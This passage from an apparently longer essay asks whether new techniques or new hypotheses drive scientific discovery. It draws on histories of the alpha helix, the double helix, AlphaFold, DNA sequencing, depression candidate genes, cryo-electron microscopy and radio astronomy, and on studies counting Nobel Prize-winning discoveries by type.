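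Theory had correctly predicted one important part, though. In 1951 Linus Pauling and his colleagues proposed the alpha helix, a coil that turned out to make up much of both proteins, by fitting together known bond lengths and angles. Kendrew, Perutz and Lawrence Bragg had tried and failed to find the same coil a year earlier. *Synthetic versus analytic approaches to protein and DNA structure determination* (Bolinska, 2018) recounts how they compared twenty candidate structures for keratin, the protein of hair and wool, and chose the one that best explained a spot at 5.1 Å in an X-ray photograph. They rejected a candidate fairly similar to the right one. The spot actually came from helices winding around one another like strands of rope. Pauling reached the better hypothesis by trusting his bond lengths more than the spot, which seemed to contradict it.

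### The double helix

The discovery of DNA's structure is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that hypotheses contribute little. James Watson and Francis Crick took none of the X-ray photographs behind their 1953 model. They used other people's measurements to build it from metal plates, and the hypothesis it represented became one of the most important results in biology.

Rosalind Franklin made the key measurements at King's College London. She discovered that DNA fibres take two forms depending on how wet they are, and that earlier photographs had been confusing because they mixed the two. *Rosalind Franklin and the Double Helix* (Elkin, 2003) describes how she pulled exceptionally thin single fibres and controlled their humidity with hydrogen gas bubbled through salt solutions. The chamber leaked so much hydrogen that her student, Raymond Gosling, feared an explosion. Her photograph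 51, taken of the wetter form in 1952, shows the X-shaped pattern of a helix. From it she worked out that each turn is 34 Å long and contains ten base pairs, 3.4 Å apart.

Her colleague Maurice Wilkins showed Watson the photograph in January 1953. In February, according to *The DNA Story, Part III*, Perutz gave Crick a report containing more of Franklin's results. She had concluded that the phosphates lay on the outside of the molecule, and she had identified the symmetry of the crystals. Crick knew that symmetry from his thesis on haemoglobin and saw at once that the two chains must run in opposite directions. Elkin writes that Crick was modelling the correct backbone within a week.

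Watson then found that the bases pair A with T and G with C. This pairing made every rung of the ladder the same width and explained why Erwin Chargaff had found roughly equal amounts of A and T, and of G and C. In their paper, Watson and Crick acknowledged knowing the "general nature" of the King's group's unpublished results. According to the US National Library of Medicine's note on the 1953 paper, they did not fully disclose how much their theory relied on Franklin's evidence.

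The same people had failed with worse data. Watson and Crick built a wrong model in 1951, after Watson misreported figures from Franklin's seminar, and Pauling published a wrong three-chain structure shortly before Watson and Crick succeeded. Good data was also not enough without model-building. *The discovery of hydrogen bonds in DNA* reports that E. Beighton, in William Astbury's laboratory at Leeds, obtained a clear helical cross in 1951, almost a year before photograph 51, but nobody at Leeds worked out a structure from it.

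Franklin might have found the structure of DNA herself. Elkin cites notebooks in which Franklin recognised that the wetter form probably had two chains, and a draft from March 1953 that describes its double-helix backbone. She had not worked out how the bases pair. *The DNA Story, Part III* says the structure would have remained elusive if others hadn't built models. Nobody knows how much longer she would have needed, or therefore how much time the hypothesis saved.

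Bolinska argues that model-building was the better strategy, regardless of who won. She compares it to the game of Twenty Questions, in which each answer eliminates some possibilities. A photograph of a large molecule eliminated more candidate structures than a bond length did, but it was often blurred and open to several readings, so it was more likely to eliminate the right one. Starting with bond lengths and angles was therefore likely to be quicker. This is a good argument for the value of reasoning, but the bond lengths and angles themselves came from X-ray studies of small molecules such as glycine, so the model-builders depended on crystallography at the start of their work as well as at the end.

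Watson and Crick also noted that the base pairing in their model suggested "a possible copying mechanism for the genetic material", which no photograph had shown. Each base determines its partner, so either chain can serve as a template for a new one. Testing this idea had to wait for a way to separate DNA by density in a fast centrifuge, which Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl helped to develop. In 1958 they used it on DNA from bacteria that they had grown in heavy nitrogen and then moved to ordinary nitrogen. After one round of copying, all the DNA had an intermediate density, as the model predicted if each new molecule keeps one old chain.

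### The Protein Data Bank and AlphaFold

Each solved structure made later ones easier to solve. If a new protein resembles a known one, a crystallographer can place the known structure in the new crystal by computer and use its phases as a first approximation. *A history of experimental phasing in macromolecular crystallography* describes this method, molecular replacement, as now the main way to get phases for proteins.

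Researchers can build on each other's protein structures only if they share them. Crystallographers set up the Protein Data Bank in 1971 with seven entries, and by 2020 it held around 170,000. *A new golden age of discovery*, a Google DeepMind essay (Griffin, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), credits the quality of the data to journals, which won't publish a protein structure unless its discoverers deposit it, and to professional curators, who hold the entries to common standards. Researchers also have to deposit many raw DNA sequences, but standards are inconsistent, so others often have to reprocess them. Decades of data from publicly funded fusion experiments remain unreleased.

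Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold on this archive. AlphaFold 2 takes a protein's amino acid sequence and searches databases for related sequences from other species. If two positions in the sequence tend to change together over evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change on one side of a contact often needs a matching change on the other. A neural network combines these clues and predicts the location of every atom. During training, the developers repeatedly compared the predicted locations with the measured ones and adjusted the network to reduce the error.

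The field also had a fair test in CASP, a competition held every two years since 1994. Its organisers ask research groups to predict protein structures that experimenters have solved but not released. In the 2020 round, AlphaFold 2's predictions of the protein backbone were typically off by about 1 Å, less than the distance between neighbouring atoms. A public database now offers 200 million predicted structures for free. Griffin and colleagues say that determining a structure by crystallography can take years and costs about $100,000, depending on the protein. At that price, the 170,000 measured structures would have cost $17 billion.

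AlphaFold's predictions are hypotheses derived from data, each with a confidence score, and many are good enough to serve as the known structure in molecular replacement. A crystallographer can then often skip the heavy-atom step, which took Kendrew's group hundreds of attempts. AI has removed a great deal of experimental work here, but only after fifty years of measurement using crystallography and DNA sequencing, which supplied the related sequences. A field without such an archive couldn't get the same result from computing power alone.

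### DNA sequencing

Until the 1970s, biologists had no practical way to read the letters of a gene. Walter Gilbert and Allan Maxam spent about two years working out a stretch of 24 letters. With Frederick Sanger's 1977 method, biologists could read hundreds at a time.

Sanger used the enzyme that cells use to copy DNA. Given a single strand of DNA, the enzyme builds the matching strand letter by letter. Sanger ran the reaction in four tubes and added to each a small amount of a different altered letter, which the enzyme can attach but cannot build on. Suppose the new strand begins ACGGT. In the tube with altered G, some copies stop at the third letter, some at the fourth, and the rest carry on to a later G. An electric field then pulls the fragments through a gel, in which short ones travel further. The contents of each tube run in their own lane, side by side, and the researcher reads the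 sequence from the shortest fragment upwards by noting which lane each one is in.

The method requires no hypothesis about what the sequence will be, and early results surprised people. In 1977 Sanger's group read the roughly 5,400 letters of a small virus's genome, mostly with a slightly older method, and found overlapping genes, in which the same letters coded for two different proteins. Before the Human Genome Project finished, geneticists bet on the number of human genes. The lowest guess, 25,947, won, but the present count of protein-coding genes is lower still, between 19,000 and 20,000.

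That project used automated versions of Sanger's method, with coloured dyes in place of the four lanes. Machines introduced from 2005 read many fragments in parallel. In the most common design, the operator fixes fragments of DNA to a glass surface and copies each one into a small cluster. The machine then adds letters that carry a coloured dye and a removable block, so each cluster grows by exactly one letter. It photographs the colours, removes the dye and block, and repeats. The machine needs about 620 million fragments of 150 letters to cover the 3.1 billion letters of a human genome 30 times, enough to correct most errors.

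The US National Human Genome Research Institute put the cost of sequencing a human genome at about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022. If the cost had halved every two years, the rate often quoted for computing, it would have been around $70,000 in 2022. By 2025 one manufacturer, Ultima Genomics, was advertising a genome for $80, a price that covers the chemicals but not the staff or the analysis.

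Sanger's method was a new way of observing, while the later sequencing machines mainly increased throughput. But the increase was so large that researchers could pursue new questions, such as those that require comparing the genomes of half a million people, which nobody could do at $95 million per genome.

### Depression genes chosen by hypothesis

Psychiatric genetics is a rare case where hypothesis-driven and data-driven research can be compared on the same question. Twin studies suggest that genetic differences account for about 37% of the variation in people's risk of major depression. In the 1990s researchers could afford to test only a few variants, so they chose genes on biological grounds. The favourite was the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that many antidepressants block. The gene contains a common variant long enough to detect cheaply.

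Results were inconsistent, and a 2003 study offered a reason, reporting that the variant raised the risk of depression mainly in people who had been through stressful events. By 2018 other papers had cited it more than 8,000 times. *The Genetics of Major Depression*, a 2014 review, counted almost 200 genes that researchers had tested. Researchers had pooled the results for 26 of them, and seven of those appeared to have a significant effect.

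Border and colleagues (2019), in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, searched the literature for genes that at least ten papers had linked to depression, and tested the 18 they found. They registered their analysis plan in advance and used samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. They looked at several measures of depression and at interactions with trauma and poverty. To avoid missing a real effect, they used a statistical threshold about 60,000 times more lenient than the standard one for whole-genome scans.

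Border and colleagues found only one variant with an effect, a tiny one on the severity of symptoms, and none of the interactions passed the threshold. As a set, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than the rest of the genome. The same data did show that childhood trauma multiplied the odds of depression by 1.66, which counts against the argument by defenders of the older work that large studies measure depression and stress too crudely. In simulations, the team would still have detected effects large enough for small studies to find, even if half of the diagnoses and half of the reports of trauma had been assigned at random.

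The alternative is a genome-wide association study, which tests millions of common variants without favouring any gene. Researchers usually measure the variants with a chip, which is cheaper than sequencing, and fill in the gaps from genomes that others have sequenced. With so many tests, a p-value threshold of 0.05 would produce tens of thousands of false positives, so the field requires a p-value below 0.00000005. Border and colleagues took the 16 strongest results from one such study and tested them in a separate sample. Three passed the threshold they had used for the old candidates, which was within the range of two to seven they expected because the effects are so small.

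The scans have since grown much larger. *Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations implicating cell types* (2025) combined data from 688,808 people with depression and over 4.3 million without it. Of the 18,737 genes tested, DRD2, which codes for a dopamine receptor and is one of the old 18, had the strongest signal. A random set of 18 genes would include the top one about once in a thousand tries, so the biologists' reasoning may have had some value. However, a neighbouring gene, NCAM1, scored about as well in one analysis of which gene in the region is responsible. Also, 1,568 genes showed some association, so a random 18 would usually include one or two of them.

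The field lacked a way to find out that its hypotheses were wrong, and scanning the whole genome would not have provided one with the small samples typical at the time. The strongest single variant in an earlier scan raised the odds of depression by 4.4%, and detecting it reliably would take about 34,100 people. In a review of 103 studies of gene–environment interactions from 2000 to 2009, the median sample was 345. In the same review, 96% of new findings were statistically significant, but only 27% of attempts to replicate them were. Cheap genotyping and very large samples settled in one paper what some 25 years of small studies had not. Even so, *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* (2026) still reviews claims about single candidate genes, and describes strong, repeatable effects from any one of them as unlikely.

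The scans haven't explained depression either. Scores that combine all the variants account for at most 5.8% of the variation in risk, and the mechanisms remain largely unknown, according to the 2025 analysis. An association identifies a place in the genome, but someone still has to propose what the gene there does and how it affects mood.

### What a genetic association is worth to a drug company

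Such associations can be valuable long before anyone fully understands them. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, matched 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease with 81,939 links between genes and traits. A pair counted as having genetic support if variation in the target's gene was associated with the same or a very similar disease. Drug programmes with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from the first clinical trials to the market as those without it.

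About 10% of clinical programmes end in approval, and about 7% of the pairs that reached trials had genetic support. A ratio of 2.6 then implies success rates of roughly 9% without support and 23% with it. A company would need about 11 programmes for each approved drug without support and about 4 with it. Few changes to laboratory technique prevent that many failed trials. The ratio was 3.7 for genes from a catalogue of single-gene diseases, and above 3 for blood, metabolic, respiratory and hormonal diseases.

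The size of a variant's effect made no difference. This is plausible because a common variant may change a gene's activity only slightly, while a drug can nearly switch the protein off. For example, variants with small effects on cholesterol lie near HMGCR, which encodes the protein that statins block. So the tiny effects of variants linked to depression don't rule out useful drug targets.

The 2.6 figure calls for caution. Minikel and colleagues found that most of the genetic support came to light after the drug programme had begun, which means that few companies chose their targets this way. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* made the same objection to earlier estimates, and considered the gain from choosing targets by genetics in advance unclear. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to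 be approved?*, did test the prediction on later outcomes, and it held for diseases caused by single genes. *ct-validation* (2026) notes that the 2.6 figure is hard to reproduce because it relies on a commercial database, and offers open software for repeating the analysis.

Most genetic associations also don't lead to an approved drug. For type 2 diabetes, Minikel and colleagues found that 4 of 19 genes behind inherited forms of the disease were targets of approved drugs, compared with 1 of 217 genes known only from genome-wide scans before 2020. When genetics did motivate a drug programme, the first trial came an average of 13 years after the association was found, and approval came after an average of 21. Genetics helps researchers choose between targets, but testing those targets still takes most of the time and money it otherwise would.

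In *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, Albergotti (2026) argues that the next generation of drugs comes from brute-force analysis of large datasets rather than elegant hypotheses, though he names none of the drugs. He draws the contrast too sharply, because "Blocking this protein will help people with this disease" is a hypothesis whether it came from a theory of serotonin or a scan of a million genomes. Evidence from genetics indicates that hypotheses from genome scans can succeed much more often than those from theory.

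### Electron microscopy

Crystallography reveals molecules and sequencing reveals genes, but neither shows how a cell is laid out. For that, biologists needed a better microscope. The smallest separation that a microscope can resolve is roughly

d = λ/(2n sin a)

where a is half the angle of the cone of rays that the lens collects and n is the refractive index of the material in front of it. For green light and a very good lens, d is about 180 nanometres (1,800 Å). Most bacteria are larger than that, but a ribosome, the machine in which cells make proteins, is only 20 to 30 nanometres across.

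Electrons also behave as waves. After acceleration through 100,000 volts, their wavelength is 0.0037 nanometres, over 100,000 times shorter than that of green light. Magnetic coils can focus them, but these lenses blur rays that arrive at a steep angle, so designers use a very narrow cone of rays. With sin a at 0.01, the smallest distance the microscope can resolve, d, is about 0.19 nanometres. That is fifty times the electrons' wavelength, but still about a thousand times smaller than the limit for a light microscope.

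Ernst Ruska, who built the first electron microscopes in Berlin with Max Knoll from 1931, later recalled that when he began he hadn't heard of Louis de Broglie's 1924 proposal that electrons have a wavelength. He was thinking of electrons as particles, although textbooks often present the microscope as an application of de Broglie's idea. When he learned about the waves, he was disappointed that they would limit his microscope's resolution, as light waves limit that of a light microscope, until he calculated how short they were.

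Biologists couldn't use the electron microscope on cells straight away. Electrons travel only in a vacuum, which dries a cell out, and most cells are too thick for them to pass through. In 1945 Keith Porter, Albert Claude and Ernest Fullam published pictures of a whole chick cell that had spread thin enough at the edges for electrons to pass through. The pictures showed a lace-like network inside the cell. In the following decade others learned to preserve cells with osmium, embed them in plastic and cut slices less than a tenth of a micrometre thick. George Palade then described the folded inner membranes of mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy, and the small particles that turned out to be ribosomes.

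Some of what they saw was new, but other images settled old arguments. Camillo Golgi had described a structure inside nerve cells in 1898, and for half a century biologists disagreed about whether it was real or a product of his stain. Electron micrographs showed that it was real and consisted of a stack of flattened membranes. Santiago Ramón y Cajal had argued since the late 1880s that nerve cells are separate from one another, while Golgi believed that they form a continuous network. The gap between two nerve cells at a typical synapse is about 20 nanometres wide, too narrow for any light microscope of the time to show. Cajal persuaded most of his colleagues with other evidence, but nobody saw the gap directly until electron microscopists did in the 1950s, over sixty years after he had proposed the right hypothesis.

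Electron micrographs could also mislead. From the 1950s, microscopists described folded pockets in the membranes of bacteria, named them mesosomes and proposed several functions for them. By the 1980s it was fairly clear that the chemicals used to preserve the bacteria had produced the pockets. When researchers froze the cells quickly instead, the pockets did not appear.

Freezing became the basis of cryo-electron microscopy. In the early 1980s Jacques Dubochet's group found that a thin film of water plunged into very cold liquid ethane solidifies too fast for ice crystals to form, which leaves proteins in something close to their natural state. The electron beam destroys proteins quickly, so the microscopist has to use few electrons, which makes each picture mostly noise. Software groups many thousands of pictures of the same kind of molecule by viewing direction, averages each group and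 combines the averages into a three-dimensional map. Averaging 10,000 pictures reduces random noise a hundredfold, because the noise falls with the square root of the number of pictures. The method needs no crystal, and it has no phase problem because the lenses form a real image.

For years the maps were too coarse to show individual atoms or even the path of the protein chain. Richard Henderson calculated in 1995 that the physics allowed much finer detail, which suggested that the equipment was at fault. One weak point was the camera. Film was slow to use, and digital cameras converted the electrons into light, which spread out and blurred the picture. Direct detectors, which came into general use around 2012, register the electrons themselves and are fast enough to record each exposure as a series of frames. The beam makes molecules drift slightly during the exposure, and software can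 now line up the frames to remove the resulting blur.

Results followed within a year or so. In 2013 researchers in San Francisco published a 3.4 Å structure of TRPV1, the protein nerve cells use to detect heat and chilli peppers. Proteins of this type sit in membranes and are very hard to crystallise. In early 2020 another group published the structure of the new coronavirus's spike protein about five weeks after the virus's genome became public. Later that year, two groups reached about 1.2 Å with a very stable protein, enough to distinguish individual atoms.

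In cryo-electron microscopy, a hypothesis can directly bias the result. Software aligns noisy images by comparing them with a reference, and the choice of reference can determine the structure that emerges. Aligning a thousand images of pure noise with a photograph of Albert Einstein and averaging them produces an image of his face. Critics argued in 2013 that a published structure of an HIV protein had arisen in this way. Laboratories guard against this bias by splitting the images into two halves, processing each half independently and checking that the two resulting maps agree.

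### The trouble with choosing cases

These three techniques are famous because they worked, and a different list of cases would make ideas look more important than technique. Djajadikerta, in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, points to James Clerk Maxwell, who replaced a patchwork of laws about electricity and magnetism with a few equations that implied the existence of radio waves, which nobody had detected. He also recalls that the theories of Hendrik Lorentz and Albert Einstein explained the known measurements of light about equally well. Einstein's theory won because it led to further results, including the equivalence of mass and energy.

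The same case can support opposite conclusions. Djajadikerta describes how William Farr mapped cholera deaths in London in 1849, found more of them on low ground and blamed bad air. He argues that Farr couldn't have found the real cause in data organised around air, and that it took microscopes and culture dishes to establish that germs cause disease. But microscopists had seen bacteria in the 1670s, and for nearly two centuries few people connected them with epidemics. John Snow also identified the water supply as the source without any new instrument. In 1854 Farr's office supplied him with the addresses of people who had died of cholera. The only thing missing from the data was which company piped water to each house, and Snow found that out because he already suspected the water. The death rate per house was more than eight times as high among customers of the company that drew its water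 from the dirtier part of the Thames.

Failures are harder to find, particularly failures of technique. Perutz's 22 years on haemoglobin look like wise persistence because labelling the protein with mercury worked. A sensible funder might have stopped him in 1949, and historians seldom write about people who spent as long on a method that never worked. Wrong hypotheses are easier to find because scientists publish tests of them. If a history includes failed hypotheses but only successful instruments, instruments will look like the better investment.

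Case histories also can't show what would have happened otherwise, but they can show that something is possible. The myoglobin case shows that nature can be stranger than any existing theory predicts, and the double helix case shows that people with a good hypothesis can learn more from a set of measurements than those who made them had.

The genetic studies are better evidence because they include failures. Border and colleagues chose their 18 genes by how often people had studied them, whatever the results, and Minikel and colleagues included drugs that never reached the market. To learn how often technique comes first across science as a whole, someone would similarly have to choose discoveries by a rule that ignores how each one came about.

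## Counts of major discoveries: how often a new method came first

Nobel Prizes offer a sample of discoveries that nobody chose with the debate over technique and theory in mind. Estimates of the share of prizes given for a method range from 28% to 82%, mostly because researchers define "method" differently.

### Greenwald's 77 awards

In *There Is Nothing So Theoretical as a Good Method*, Greenwald (2012) listed 13 disputes between theories in psychology. The disputes were 44 years old on average, and he judged that only one had ended. It concerned whether people imagine a rotating object using something like a picture or something like a description, and brain scans and magnetic stimulation of the brain had settled it in favour of pictures. Greenwald wondered whether other sciences handled their theories better, so he looked at what their most prestigious prizes were for.

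He sorted all 77 awards in physics, chemistry and medicine from 1991 to 2011 into contributions to method and contributions to theory, using the official citations and press releases. A prize split between two achievements counted as two awards. The last column of the table leaves out awards for work that used existing methods.

| Field | Method | Theory | Share for method | Share for a new method |
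|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 21 | 2 | 91% | 42% |
| Chemistry | 22 | 4 | 85% | 69% |
| Physics | 20 | 8 | 71% | 61% |
| All | 63 | 14 | 82% | 58% |

The drop from 82% to 58% comes from the 29% of method awards that went to people who made ingenious use of an existing method. Stanley Prusiner, for example, discovered prions (infectious proteins) with techniques that others had used to isolate genes and work out their functions. Most method awards in medicine were for this kind of use.

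Greenwald did all the coding himself, though he published his reasons for each award. His definition of method covers almost any achievement that wasn't a theory. The awards he coded as method include those for discovering the tau lepton (a heavy relative of the electron), fullerenes (hollow cages of carbon atoms) and the accelerating expansion of the universe. Few physicists would call any of these a method. Even the 58% may be too high, because Greenwald doesn't list giant magnetoresistance (a large change in a material's electrical resistance in a magnetic field) among the uses of existing methods. The press release he quotes credits that 1988 discovery to techniques from the 1970s. At least one doubtful decision lowers the method count instead, since he coded Charles Kao's work on sending light through glass fibres as theory.

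*Polydoxon Transformations and Scientific Reward in Physics* (2026) sorts physics prizes into new theories, surprising discoveries, experiments that favoured some theories over others, and experiments that prepared a field to make such advances later. It treats the first physics prize, awarded to Wilhelm Röntgen for X-rays, as a surprising discovery that set off a burst of new theories, whereas Greenwald counts it as a prize for a method of producing X-rays.

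Greenwald does not conclude that theory matters little. The press releases often described how existing theories had helped the winners design their methods. Those methods then produced data that led to theories nobody could have conceived before. He also suggests that theory prizes may be rare in physics because important theories are hard to produce.

### Krauss's 761 discoveries

Alexander Krauss, of the London School of Economics and the Spanish National Research Council, has made much larger counts. *Redefining the scientific method* (Krauss, 2024) covers 761 major discoveries: all 533 that won Nobel Prizes from 1901 to 2022, including those in economics, and 228 others from seven books on the greatest scientists and discoveries. He used each discovery's main publication to record whether the discoverers had observed something, run an experiment, tested a hypothesis, or used what he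 calls a sophisticated method or instrument.

Every prizewinning discovery in Krauss's data used a sophisticated method or instrument, so Krauss calls such tools a necessary condition for discovery in contemporary science. But the category includes mathematics and statistics, so Roger Penrose's 1965 proof about black holes qualifies, and statistical methods alone featured in 62% of all the discoveries. It is hard to think of a modern discovery that would not qualify. In the same data, more discoveries involved testing a hypothesis (81%) than involved an experiment (75%). This counts against the idea that hypotheses are marginal, although Krauss did not record how hard they were to think of.

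Krauss (2026), in *Discovery tools*, defined a method more narrowly, as a technique or instrument that people can apply to different questions. By that definition, 149 of the 533 prizewinning discoveries (28%) were methods. Much of the gap between this figure and Greenwald's 82% comes from the difference in definitions. Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026), in *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science*, give fullerenes and giant magnetoresistance as examples of discoveries that are not methods, but Greenwald coded both as methods.

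A discovery that isn't itself a method may still depend on a new method. AcademicJobs, a careers site that summarised another of Krauss's papers, reports three routes to a Nobel Prize. In 25% of cases the discoverers invented a tool and then used it, in 47% they adopted a tool others had made, and in 28% the tool was the discovery. The gap between tool and discovery averaged about 30 years in the 1800s, while 51% of discoveries since 1975 came within four years of the tool.

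Krauss takes short gaps between a new tool and a discovery as evidence that tools trigger discoveries, but such gaps could also arise by chance. Suppose a field gets a useful new tool every eight years and makes its discoveries at random times. Half of the discoveries would then fall within four years of the latest tool, even if the tools had nothing to do with them. The gaps may be shorter now than in the 1800s partly because new tools appear more often.

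In *Predictable serendipity* (2026), Krauss notes that accounts of about one in six major discoveries mention a lucky moment. He argues that even these discoveries usually came from the first use of a powerful new tool, which other researchers could have used to find the same thing. One of his examples is the discharge tube that led Röntgen to X-rays. But the tube alone was not enough, since physicists had been experimenting with such tubes for about twenty years before Röntgen noticed the rays in 1895.

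*Discovery tools* also looks at where tools come from. Krauss picked out ten tools that contributed to the most prizewinning discoveries, including the electron microscope, the laser, the centrifuge and PCR, which makes millions of copies of a small DNA sample. He found that their inventors usually began with a practical limit of an existing tool. Arne Tiselius, for instance, developed electrophoresis, which separates molecules with an electric field, because the ultracentrifuge separated proteins poorly. X-ray diffraction fits this pattern less well because it began as a test of a hypothesis.

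Krauss estimates that six of the ten tools cost less than $1,000 to develop in 2025 prices. Kary Mullis said that PCR required only "a test tube, a few simple reagents and a source of heat". The inventors were 34 years old on average, and half were not yet professors. The cost estimates seem to leave out salaries and the laboratories where the inventors already worked. Even so, the low costs fit Amodei's point that such projects often had little money, though some of the tools could not be developed until earlier ones existed.

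Krauss also argues, in his 2025 paper *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods*, that new methods open new fields. *Discovery tools* found that prizewinning methods were more likely to open a field than other prizewinning discoveries were. However, it set a low bar for a new field, requiring only a recognised founder and at least 25 Google Scholar results for a phrase such as "field of genetics".

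### Methods in ordinary papers

In addition to prizewinners, Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann studied more than three million papers from the natural sciences, medicine, engineering and agriculture. They found that the share of papers whose main contribution is a method rose from about 20% in 1980 to 40% in 2019, a result they also published in a shorter article, *The rise of methods-driven science* (2026). The share rose among both heavily cited and rarely cited papers.

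There were too many papers to read, so the researchers trained software on titles and abstracts from ten pairs of journals. One journal in each pair specialised in methods, such as *Journal of Neuroscience Methods*, and the other covered the same subject more generally. The software learned which words distinguished the two, and classified about 94% of papers from these journals correctly. It may be less accurate on papers from other journals. For example, it could mistake a biology paper that describes software and data at length for a methods paper, even if the main result is about cells.

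The share grew fastest between 1988 and 1991, when it rose by 3.4 percentage points a year among the most cited 1% of papers, compared with 0.1 before. Krauss and colleagues attribute this to cheap computers and larger datasets. But Web of Science, their main database, generally holds authors' abstracts only from 1991 onwards, so the share may have risen because the software had more text to analyse. They report that fewer than 3% of papers lacked a title, abstract or date. If that is also true of papers from the 1980s, missing abstracts would not explain the rise.

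If the doubling is real, scientists publish more methods than they used to. That does not show that they lack methods, and may even suggest that methods have become less scarce. Many of these methods are also statistical or computational, so the figure is weak evidence about new ways of observing nature.

### Seen first or predicted first

A count by the philosopher Samuel Schindler bears more directly on the dispute about hypotheses. His *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (2025) classifies the 71 achievements that physics prizes recognised from 1972 to 2024. Of these, 27 (38%) were instruments or techniques, ten were general theories, and one was the modelling of Earth's climate. The other 33 were discoveries of a new kind of thing, such as a particle or a state of matter, or of a new property of one. Scientists observed 19 of these before anyone had correctly explained them, and predicted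 the other 14 before observing them.

The median wait for a correct explanation was one year when the observation came first, but the median wait for an observation was 38 years when the prediction came first. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson, for example, almost half a century before the Large Hadron Collider detected it. The 14 cases in which the prediction came first are the best support in any of these counts for the view that technique is the bottleneck, because a correct hypothesis had usually been available for decades.

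The one-year figure probably makes explanation look too easy, though. Nobel committees almost always wait to give a prize for an observation until someone has explained it, so unexplained observations are missing from the data. Some explanations also took a long time, and superconductivity went without a correct one for 46 years. Schindler suggests the data are also biased against predicted discoveries, since the committee may think one deserves a prize only if the experiment was especially hard.

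The split between 19 and 14 also depends on how Schindler treats predictions that the discoverers did not use. James Bjorken predicted in 1967 how electrons would scatter if protons contained smaller particles, but his work did not guide the experimenters who saw this pattern in 1968, so Schindler counts the evidence for quarks as observed first. He does the same for the first planet found around a Sun-like star and for the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. If he had gone by dates alone, all three would have counted as predicted first, making the split 16 observed first and 17 predicted first.

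Some discoveries belong to a chain in which observation and theory alternate. In 1964 James Cronin and Val Fitch unexpectedly found that certain particle decays violate a symmetry between matter and antimatter. Makoto Kobayashi and Toshihide Maskawa explained this in 1973 by proposing a third family of quarks, which experimenters later found. Cronin and Fitch won a Nobel Prize in 1980, and Kobayashi and Maskawa won one in 2008, so this chain adds one prize to the count for observation and one to the count for theory.

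The committee's choice of winners can also distort a count that relies on prize citations. Of Schindler's 33 discoveries, the prize went only to experimenters in 21, only to theorists in eight and to both in four. Theorists had predicted both the Higgs boson and the W and Z particles, but only theorists won for the Higgs and only experimenters won for the W and Z. Someone using Greenwald's approach would probably code the Higgs as theory and the W and Z as method. Krauss presents the 2015 detection of gravitational waves as a triumph of method, because it took detectors that could register a movement of one ten-thousandth of a proton's width, while Schindler lists it as a prediction that came true. Both are right, because the detection depended on those detectors and nobody would have built them without Einstein's theory.

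### Necessary ingredients and scarce ones

An ingredient is necessary if a discovery could not have happened without it, and scarce if having it earlier would have made the discovery happen sooner. The yeast researcher needs flasks for every experiment, but a shortage of flasks doesn't hold her up. Krauss's finding that all prizewinners used a sophisticated method is about necessity. To judge whether a tool was scarce, we have to look at what people did once they had it. If several of them soon made the same discovery independently, the tool was probably what had been missing, but if they used it for decades without making the discovery, they must have lacked something else.

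Kellermann, Cordes and colleagues (2009), in *The exploration of the unknown*, argue that radio astronomy's great discoveries came from people with powerful new instruments, not from attempts to test theories. Karl Jansky discovered radio waves from the Milky Way while looking for the source of interference on transatlantic telephone calls. In 1942 J. Stanley Hey investigated apparent jamming of British radar and found that the noise came from the Sun. George Southworth independently detected radio waves from the Sun a few months later at Bell Laboratories.

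The discovery of pulsars followed the same pattern. Jocelyn Bell, a graduate student at Cambridge, noticed their regular pulses in 1967 with a telescope built to study the twinkling of radio sources. Around the same time, Charles Schisler, an American air force officer, independently found ten pulsars with a missile-warning radar in Alaska, but had to keep the work secret. Pulsars are spinning neutron stars. Two astronomers had proposed neutron stars in a 1930s paper, but Bell and her supervisor did not know of it. The discoverers needed sensitive receivers, which were scarce, but did not need the hypothesis.

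The cosmic microwave background is a very different case, because the instrument and the prediction both existed for nearly two decades before the discovery. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson found it in the 1960s while trying to explain noise in an antenna. George Gamow had predicted it about 20 years earlier, and Robert Dicke could have detected it in 1946 with a simple receiver he had built to measure water vapour in the atmosphere. Andrew McKellar had noticed an effect of the radiation on molecules in space, but nobody connected his result with Gamow's prediction. Two Soviet scientists, A. G. Doroshkevich and Igor Novikov, looked for evidence in a 1961 paper from Bell Laboratories that reported excess noise, but they mistranslated it and concluded that the noise came from the atmosphere. Scientists lacked a connection between published findings, like the one Swanson later made about fish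 oil.

Theoretical calculations sometimes misled astronomers. In 1968 the US National Radio Astronomy Observatory rejected a proposal to search for water in space with its 140-foot telescope, because calculations suggested the signal would be too weak. Another group soon found a strong signal with a dish less than a sixth as wide. Two of the most successful radio telescopes, at Jodrell Bank in England and Arecibo in Puerto Rico, owed their size to mistaken calculations. William Gordon designed the Arecibo dish to study the upper atmosphere and made it much larger than that work required. Astronomers later used it to find the first planets outside the solar system and evidence of gravitational waves.

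Discoveries in radio astronomy may depend on new instruments more than discoveries in most sciences do. Astronomers can't run experiments on stars, and the first people to observe the sky at a new wavelength were likely to see something unexpected. A biologist with a slightly better microscope can't expect the same. Kellermann and colleagues suggest that new telescopes are most likely to reveal new phenomena when they improve some capability at least tenfold.

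### What prizes leave out

Nobel Prizes are a biased sample of important science. Nobel's will specifies a discovery or invention in physics, a discovery or improvement in chemistry and a discovery in medicine, and doesn't mention theory. Schindler notes that the physics committee was heavily biased against theoretical work until the First World War. Committees also don't give prizes to the dead, and for the discoveries Schindler classes as predicted first, the median time from prediction to prize was 52 years. The theorists behind the discoveries honoured in 2001, 2017 and 2022 had all died by then.

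Counts of prizes also leave out failures, even more completely than case histories do, so they can't show whether new tools or new theories succeed more often. Suppose that 80 of 100 prize-winning discoveries began with a new tool and 20 with a new theory. If scientists had built 8,000 tools and proposed 400 theories, 1% of the tools and 5% of the theories would have succeeded. If they had built 800 tools and proposed 20,000 theories, the same 100 discoveries would mean success rates of 10% for tools and 0.1% for theories.

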